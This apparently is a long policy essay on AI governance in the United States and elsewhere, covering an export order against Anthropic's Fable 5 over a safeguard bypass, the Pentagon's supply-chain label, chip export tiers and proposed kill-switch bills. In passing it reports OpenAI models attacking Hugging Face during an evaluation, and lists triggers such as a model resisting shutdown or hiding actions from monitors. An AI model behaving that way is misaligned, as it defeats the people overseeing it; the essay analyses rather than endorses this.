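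In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company claims that it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. This is less reassuring than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If 1 percent of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent of the others, somebody who tried 100 times would have a chance of

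1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent, of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's answer is that it also monitors for patterns of misuse, and that the few replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with Kessler's testimony, which named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. But CAISI may have tested the original safeguards only after the order, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. CAISI has not published its results, so the public knows about the test only from Anthropic, the company being tested.

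It is hard to say how much danger the repair removed. Anthropic reports that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do everything that Amazon's report showed Fable 5 doing. If so, the new classifier prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used one of those models instead. If Sacks is right about the cyber weapon, the repair mattered a great deal, but the government has released no evidence that would let others check his claim.

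Anthropic also made promises that could matter more than the classifier. It will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will share what it learns about ways round those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. It has also begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating such weaknesses. The scale would rate each technique by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this might have helped to settle the argument in June.

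### What defenders lost

The people who repair software lost a tool they were already using. Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, feared companies would stop building models that could do defensive research. *On Fable and Export Controls*, by AI Village, a group of security researchers, adds that attackers now exploit newly reported flaws faster than they used to, and that many independent programmers rely on AI to keep up.

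Nobody seems to have counted the flaws that went unrepaired or the attacks that succeeded during those 18 days, so the size of this loss is as uncertain as that of the gain. Anthropic's older models also remained available. Anthropic admits that, even with the order over, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

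The order was also poorly matched to the problem. As written, it let every American keep using Fable 5 with the weakness unrepaired, but barred a hospital's security team in Canada. This focus on foreigners is typical of threat logic, but an American criminal could have exploited the weakness just as easily. In practice, the order protected against Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Officials worried about distillation by Chinese companies had a better reason to consider nationality, but that would not explain a ban covering every other country.

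### Could an ordinary procedure have done the same?

A case from 2025 suggests that it could. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out computer tasks. Together they could have let an attacker take over systems the agent was using. In September, OpenAI reported that it had fixed them within one business day. This is also a company's account of its own conduct, but the repair did not require a ban, a threat of prosecution or a worldwide shutdown.

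The government can reply that OpenAI cooperated and Anthropic did not. An official said the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to delay the release, and a critical article in Lawfare argues that the company dismissed the warning. Voluntary testing also failed to prevent the dispute, although Anthropic says the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. When testing is voluntary and a company and its testers disagree about whether a weakness is serious, the testers cannot force the company to act.

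But regulators can have legal power without emergency powers. They can order a carmaker to recall a car under ordinary law, which sets out what they have to prove. The United States had no equivalent for AI, and Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that this gap led the government to rely on blunt tools. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress raised the same concern with Lutnick in June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem.

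The threat of a ban probably made Anthropic act faster and promise more. The need for the ban itself is much less clear. The company and the government worked together on the repair for about two weeks, and they could have done so with only Fable 5's cybersecurity functions switched off. Officials have not publicly given any reason to think this would not have been enough.

### The supply chain label

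Three months earlier, the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for the opposite reason. The company had a $200 million contract and was the first to put a frontier model on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use Claude, its family of models, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

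On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". His department ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Nobody had applied the label to an American company before.

Courts have disagreed about the label because the Pentagon used two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The second law also covers anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority thought that training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as this (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's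 good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Samuel Morse expects it to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

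The Pentagon has a reasonable safety argument. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will not refuse a task in the middle of an operation. But the department could have bought from another company without declaring Anthropic a danger to the country. The majority thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. Even if that is true, the label also affected other companies' defence work and gave AI developers a reason to hesitate before building in limits that the military might not want.

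### Which safety standard?

Neither of the two decisions established how safe a model has to be. In March the government punished Anthropic for restrictions that were too firm, and in June for restrictions that were too easy to get round. The decisions look inconsistent, but they make more sense as decisions about who should control the technology, with few limits for the American military and strict ones for foreigners.

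Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and some safety organisations have used talk of an arms race to rush models into military use before anyone has shown that they meet the standards required of other defence equipment. Engineers judge nuclear plants and weapons against risk thresholds, which state how much danger society will accept, such as the Pentagon's 1968 limit on accidental nuclear explosions. No such thresholds exist for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West say these groups have filled the gap with vaguer ideas of safety. They expect a race to the bottom that would make the United States less secure.

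Their argument fits the dispute over autonomous weapons better than the June order. Officials who want to use a model for any lawful purpose still have to show that it is reliable enough for each purpose, and a race with China does not make it more reliable. In June, by contrast, security officials demanded more caution than the company thought possible. According to press accounts, they wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many specialists think no current model can provide them.

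A historical reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is also that treating a technology as a security matter does not always lower standards, since the strict threshold for nuclear weapons came from the Defense Department. But the department was slow to apply it to older weapons. A threshold protects people only if somebody can enforce it against officials who want the weapon ready. AI also has no agreed measure of danger, so applying the rules for aircraft or reactors to it would not supply a threshold.

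### Testing in Britain and the United States

The best evidence in favour of security treatment comes from government testing. The UK AI Security Institute kept publishing after its change of name, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute's experts got round the safeguards of every system they tested, using methods that worked for many kinds of harmful request. But in biology, finding such a method took about 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. Companies had evidently learned to make their safeguards harder to defeat, and the institute had told some of them which weaknesses to fix.

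Little of the credit is due to the new name, because the institute was already testing models and publishing results in 2024, when it still had "safety" in its title. Its record does show that a body with a security mandate can tell the public a good deal without giving attackers instructions they could use. The same report also covered people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, which has little to do with hostile states.

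CAISI also published evaluations for a while. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to misuse than the American models it compared them with. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

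The centre, now called CAISSI, has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reported in November. The head of its parent institute is filling in. Some people think the staff's informal reporting to the White House might bring the centre more money and influence. It might also soften the centre's findings, as critics fear, and outsiders would find that hard to notice without published results.

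Silence matters for safety because a problem that one company has already seen may catch another unprepared, as happened at Three Mile Island. CAISSI can still warn companies privately, and some details should stay private until a fix is ready. But independent researchers can't check or improve its methods. This is a bad time to lose their help because there is still no standard way to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether an agent had completed its task, such as booking the right flight, which could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

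### Protecting the weights

Security agencies can probably help most by keeping AI models from being stolen. The NSA knows far more than companies do about how foreign intelligence services work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, listed 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware. It set out five levels of protection and suggested that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach the highest.

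Companies have responded to some of this pressure. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights, to make it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed. Outsiders cannot tell how well these measures work, and a company whose weights have been stolen may not know it.

Binding rules have moved in the other direction. The Commerce Department put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list in January 2025, under Biden, and withdrew that rule in May, under Trump, saying it stifled innovation. A year later the department used export law against people who were only typing questions into Anthropic's model. The weights fitted the law most clearly, as Rozenshtein notes, but they had never left Anthropic's servers. Even a rule limited to weights would need care, because it could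 keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model they were trying to make safe.

### A framework nobody can read

On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump told federal agencies to create a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Companies could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose trusted partners for early use. The 2 June order expressly ruled out a compulsory licensing system.

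It soon became harder to call the arrangement voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it got approval for a wider release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's framework. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the result licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches the same conclusion.

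A staged release can make people safer by giving defenders a powerful model a few weeks before everyone else, so they can repair flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic restricted Mythos for this reason. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main complaint is that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and then kept it secret.

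The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, listed what outsiders did not know about it. They could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a company that followed it could still share a model with foreign governments. If companies could not, the UK institute might lose early access to American models, and the public would lose one of the few official testers that still publish their findings.

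## Who loses access or a say when AI is a security matter?

Few countries can make advanced AI chips, and almost all of these chips depend on American technology at some stage, so US officials can limit what other countries build. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used that power to divide the world into three tiers.

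### Three tiers of countries

| Tier | Who was in it | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced private models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no limits | Almost no limits |
| 2 | Most countries, including India, Poland, Israel and Brazil | A fixed allowance per country | Companies from Tier 1 could store them there under strict security |
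| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others | BIS would usually refuse | Not allowed |

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that countries in the middle tier had not adopted export controls like the American ones. They therefore had a reason to copy American policy towards China. The limits on model weights covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, unless the developer had published the weights.

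BIS counted chips in a unit called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of each operation in bits. For Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, that gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Each middle-tier country could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. In 2024, xAI put twice as many in a single data centre. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got the same allowance as Iceland, with about 400,000.

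At roughly $30,000 a chip, the full allowance would have cost $1.5 billion, so most poor countries would have run out of money long before reaching the limit. The limit mattered more to countries that could afford to build their own AI industry. BIS let approved companies from those countries build larger data centres, but it set their limits about a year behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. Chips that approved American companies installed abroad did not count towards a country's allowance, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A middle-tier country could therefore host many more chips than it was allowed to buy, but American companies would own the extra ones.

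The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have burdened businesses and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status" (BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)).

No replacement appeared for eighteen months. In the meantime, an executive order told agencies to promote exports of American AI, and Trump negotiated with countries individually. In October 2025 he signed trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam, partly to secure minerals for chips and data centres. Mintz (2025) reports that Malaysia promised not to impose bans or quotas on critical minerals.

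Thirteen months later, BIS added Malaysia and Thailand, along with Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, to its list of places where buyers need a licence for advanced chips. BIS thinks too many chips sent to these five countries end up in China. About 40 countries were already on the list, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States if their suppliers file reports (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, but a Brazilian university there has to apply for one. The rule also restricts chips for data centres anywhere in the world that rent the equivalent of more than about 750 H100s to companies from China and other embargoed countries. Holland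 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers, because they need individual approval from BIS while designers in many other allied countries can qualify more easily.

For most of the old middle tier, this is a large improvement. Poland no longer faces a limit on chips, and BIS has dropped the control on model weights. But the 2025 rule set allowances for three years, whereas the commerce secretary can now add countries at any time after consulting one other senior official. BIS asked for public comments only once the new rule was in force. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions the rule's legal basis because BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote use. Lawyers had similarly questioned the June order against Anthropic.

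### Foreign staff at AI companies

The June order also cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at all American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to press reporting cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

Campaigners raised the subject again in the autumn, when Casiano (2026), in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*, reported the concerns of a group called Humans First. Its chair, Amy Kremer, argued that even without stealing a whole model, a spy could benefit from knowing what a company was working on and who its partners were.

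Some of the danger is real. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint reports that searches found similar parts at his home and photographs of other rooms. On 6 November he pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting communications, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

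Alfozan's case is weak support for a ban on foreign staff because he is a permanent resident of the United States, and the export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. An order like the one in June would not have affected his access. A ban would not have helped with the season's biggest scandal either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned over reported ties to an alleged Chinese spy, is an American citizen. Nvidia says his contacts with her company were ordinary business.

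A broad ban would also remove many of the people who build the models. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This figure overstates how many people a ban would affect because it includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad. The companies do not publish figures. In another count, 38 percent of researchers with papers at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. China is trying to recruit the same people, and the China Initiative had already given some of them reasons to leave.

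Just Security proposes checking people according to what they can access. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who test whether unreleased models can help with weapons or cyberattacks would also answer questions about travel, money and contacts with foreign governments, and the few who could copy a model's weights would face the strictest checks. Arms companies already do something similar, under rules that do not exclude people for their nationality alone.

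This is fairer than a ban, but Chinese researchers would still have the most trouble. Companies need a separate licence for each Chinese employee who works with controlled technology, and American policy is to refuse licences for military technology. The proposal could also lead to decisions based on secret evidence. California law normally entitles job applicants to a copy of an outside investigator's report on them, but Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and send the company only a recommendation. An engineer could then lose her job without knowing the allegation against her. That would be worse than J. Robert Oppenheimer's treatment, since he at least received a list of charges.

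While foreign researchers face more suspicion, former intelligence officials have gained influence inside AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board, and a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic. These officials understand espionage, which is expertise many companies badly need, but they are less likely to notice when a model treats job applicants unfairly.

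### Bias and fairness

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year earlier the institute had published tests of image generators, in which a request for "a poor white person" produced mostly non-white faces. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work would not change.

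Britain's regulators for discrimination and data protection mostly deal with systems that organisations already use, and have no arrangement like the institute's for testing frontier models before release. The institute is small and cannot study everything, but it is the official body best placed to find out early if a model gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English.

*Wired* reported in March 2025 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent new instructions to scientists who worked with its AI Safety Institute. Officials had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills they wanted and asked scientists to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The earlier version had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. People who lose a loan or a job to a biased program need someone to test for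 that discrimination, though testing for political bias also matters because a model that favours one party can do harm.

### The national security exemption in the EU

The EU's AI Act has strong rules against discrimination, but they do not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, so legislators had limited room to cover these systems. If police borrow an intelligence service's software to use against ordinary crime, the act applies to that use.

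Police, border and asylum authorities have no general exemption from the act, which classes many of their tools as high-risk, including lie detectors and software that helps assess asylum claims. These tools must meet requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. But legislators gave the authorities several concessions. They register such tools in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. The EU's own large migration databases, such as the one that holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, have until the end of 2030 to comply. The ban on software that infers people's emotions covers workplaces and schools but not borders, so a border guard could use a system on an asylum seeker that an employer could not legally use on a job applicant.

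The act lets police use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need permission from a judge or another independent authority first. An intelligence service that watches the same crowd for national security reasons needs no permission under the act.

The people in the crowd still have rights under national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, and courts can reject the national security label. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that governments could not avoid EU privacy law just by citing national security when they made phone companies store customers' data. But that case concerned duties on companies, and it may not help against a security service that runs its own software. People also have to know about a system before they can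 challenge it. Muslims whom the New York police watched in secret faced this difficulty.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics think warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms like these. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee also said that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers.

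Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity change what the public worries about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

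The extinction stories raised people's worry about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the stories also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
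| How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How large would the impact be? (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. About three would have passed the usual 5 percent test by chance even if there had been no real effects (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so they applied a stricter test. Only the 0.18 rise clearly passed it. The 0.42 fall, the one result that supports the critics, narrowly failed it and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in all groups also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than to threaten humanity.

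This is good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs, though years of such coverage might. Campaigners also seem to have little reason to neglect present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages stressed issues like jobs and mental health.

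The American testing centre has a small budget, so money it spends on a specialist in biological weapons cannot also pay for a specialist in discrimination. Survey answers don't compete in this way, because each worry has its own scale and a respondent can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination. A small number of officials divide the money, and many of them hear from security agencies every week. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

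The changes at the two institutes are only partial evidence of crowding out. Britain fits the critics' account fairly well, since the government dropped bias as a subject and kept the most serious dangers. In the United States, officials deleted "AI safety" along with "AI fairness", which they probably would not have done if fear of catastrophe had driven the change. A simpler explanation is that the new administration disliked both subjects.

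A survey of Americans and Britons cannot show what people elsewhere would prioritise. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither side of this debate describes the harms in poorer countries well, and gives the example of misinformation in Kenya.

### When wide access does harm

Limits on access can also protect people with little power. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) covers a September 2026 report by Anthropic that an operation linked to China had used Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and to try to recruit them as spies. China's use of AI for surveillance was also a leading reason for the first American chip controls in 2022. Opening a dangerous model to everyone would be a poor way to help people with little power, because criminals can use the same tools to break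 into a hospital that has no security team or to make fake sexual images of a schoolgirl.

The reply works best for limits on particular uses. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but that restriction did not stop the operation against the Uyghurs. The company learned of it by examining how people were using its models, which intrudes on their privacy. Chip controls also came too late for the people detained through Xinjiang's policing platform in 2017. The controls may still slow the next system of that kind, and that is part of the reason a Brazilian university now needs a licence. A Uyghur exile group that wanted to use Fable 5 to document abuses would also have lost access in June, along with everyone else.

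## What rules could keep emergency powers over AI within bounds?

The commerce secretary cut off all those users with one letter in June, and no law required him to publish his evidence or set a date for restoring access. Members of Congress have since proposed several ways to stop a dangerous model, which place very different limits on whoever uses them.

Two bills date from 23 July, in the week OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the commerce secretary a similar power with many more conditions.

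Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies to build an off switch but leave its use to them. On 16 September his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

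None of the three bills has become law, although Lieu said in August that his had to pass this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). All three will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November's elections, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stronger AI rules. He sees signs that kill switches could win large majorities in both parties. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to join them.

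### When the power starts and ends

An objective trigger is a condition that someone other than the official using the power can check. The trigger in Section 215 of the Patriot Act was so vague that a secret court accepted that nearly every American's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, wants a technical body independent of the company involved to make the finding needed to invoke emergency powers. Public anxiety or a company's own warning would not be enough. Cato's advice is mainly for state governors, because many state laws let them declare an emergency over any "man-made" disaster and then suspend regulations or commandeer private property.

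The Kill Switch Act has a fairly firm trigger, but it comes late because the secretary must first find that an incident has occurred, such as a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count. That might exclude the attack that prompted the bill, because it happened during an evaluation (Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*). Lawyers could argue that the attack still counts because breaking into another company goes beyond testing.

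The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act before any harm occurs, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". A risk can be present for years before anything happens, so the word does little to confine the power to emergencies.

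*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, proposes a published scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The idea comes from the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Government agencies would have six months to write the scale and test it against real incidents. The first version would probably involve a lot of guesswork because there is no agreed measure of danger, but companies and critics could at least argue about the same document.

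A time limit makes officials justify an order again or let it lapse, but it achieves little if the same people can renew the order without new evidence. President Bush renewed the NSA's secret phone records programme every 30 to 45 days for years. Cato therefore suggests that a governor's declaration should lapse after, for example, 14 days unless the legislature ratifies it. Pennsylvania's voters adopted a similar rule with a 21-day limit in 2021, after governors had used emergency powers during the pandemic.

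A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new written finding each time. Orders under the Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date.

### Reasons and appeals

When a government publishes its reasons for an emergency order, outsiders can check whether the order fits the danger. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its new accident estimates from people living near proposed reactors. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to publish final orders and explain any redactions. The secretary would send provisional orders only to Congress, within three days. The Kill Switch Act also requires a report to Congress but does not require publication.

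In a separate article, the Cato Institute complains that the executive can now restrict a model without publishing reasons or meeting any threshold. Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who sits on Trump's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato fears that a president could use these powers to punish a company for its model's political views. Anthropic has already won one of its two cases over the supply chain label, so Cato goes too far in claiming that companies cannot turn to the courts. But a company that doesn't know the reasons for an order has a much harder case to make.

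An appeal lets someone other than the original decision-maker review the decision. At J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing, his lawyer could not see some of the evidence against him. A developer appealing under the FRONTIER Act would get all the information the secretary had relied on, and the secretary would have to show that the evidence was adequate. However, the secretary could choose the officer who hears the appeal.

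Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. An order as short as the one in June could therefore end without any judge looking at the evidence. The Kill Switch Act is better on this point because a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order would stay in force in the meantime.

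Both bills offer these quick reviews only to the company, so a hospital or a foreign researcher who lost access would mostly depend on the company to object.

### Who decides and who checks

If one agency promotes a technology and another regulates it, the official who can stop a product is not also responsible for its sales. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after the commission had tried to do both jobs for two decades. Rasser proposes a new AI security agency, created by law, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. Critics will say that companies or politicians would control the agency anyway. He replies that in June, without such an agency, a private company's untested claim had already determined what the public could use.

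The FRONTIER Act leaves the power with the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. A new under secretary for AI security would advise the commerce secretary, who would appoint and could overrule that official. A related complaint appears in the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security, which has no duty to promote AI sales, would decide after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

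Independent examiners look for problems inside a company before they cause an accident. The Pentagon took one of its most dangerous missile designs off alert bombers in 1990 only after outside physicists examined it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would station examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also want limits on AI development that outsiders can verify and audit. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification and a "power to stop" among ten gaps in current rules.

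The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each company would still choose and pay its own verifier. The bill addresses this with licences and conflict-of-interest rules, but it would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a disaster unless they committed wilful misconduct.

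Compensation is the least developed of these safeguards. Uranium miners waited until 1990 for a compensation law. Compensation rules for AI would have to consider both people harmed by a model and people harmed by an order to switch it off. The framework paper and the British committee both address liability for harm caused by models. The framework paper warns that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail.

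Neither House bill would compensate a business if a mistaken emergency order took away a tool it relied on. Compensating everyone affected by every order could make officials too slow to act. A narrower rule could cover only direct losses, and only if a court found that the government had lacked adequate evidence.

| Device | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
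| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | Rasser: a standard evaluation for every developer |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Cato: about 14 days unless legislators agree |
| Published reasons | Report to Congress only | Final orders, with redactions | Framework paper: a public hazard scale |
| Appeal | Answer in five days; appeals court | Hearing; courts only after a final order | Kennedy: no government order to appeal against |
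| Promoter kept apart from regulator | Mostly | No | Rasser: a new agency |
| Independent examiners | None before an incident; government audit after an order | Licensed verifiers hired by the company | Framework paper: examiners stationed in companies |
| Compensation for a mistaken order | None | None | Kennedy: no government order to compensate for |

### Is this a job for security agencies?

*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) welcomes the activity in Congress but warns that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about difficult policy choices. This could happen under the Kill Switch Act, which would give the new power to CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. CISA's staff know how to trace an intrusion, but that does not help them decide how much danger justifies switching off a tool that millions of people use. The FRONTIER Act's supporters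 argue that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

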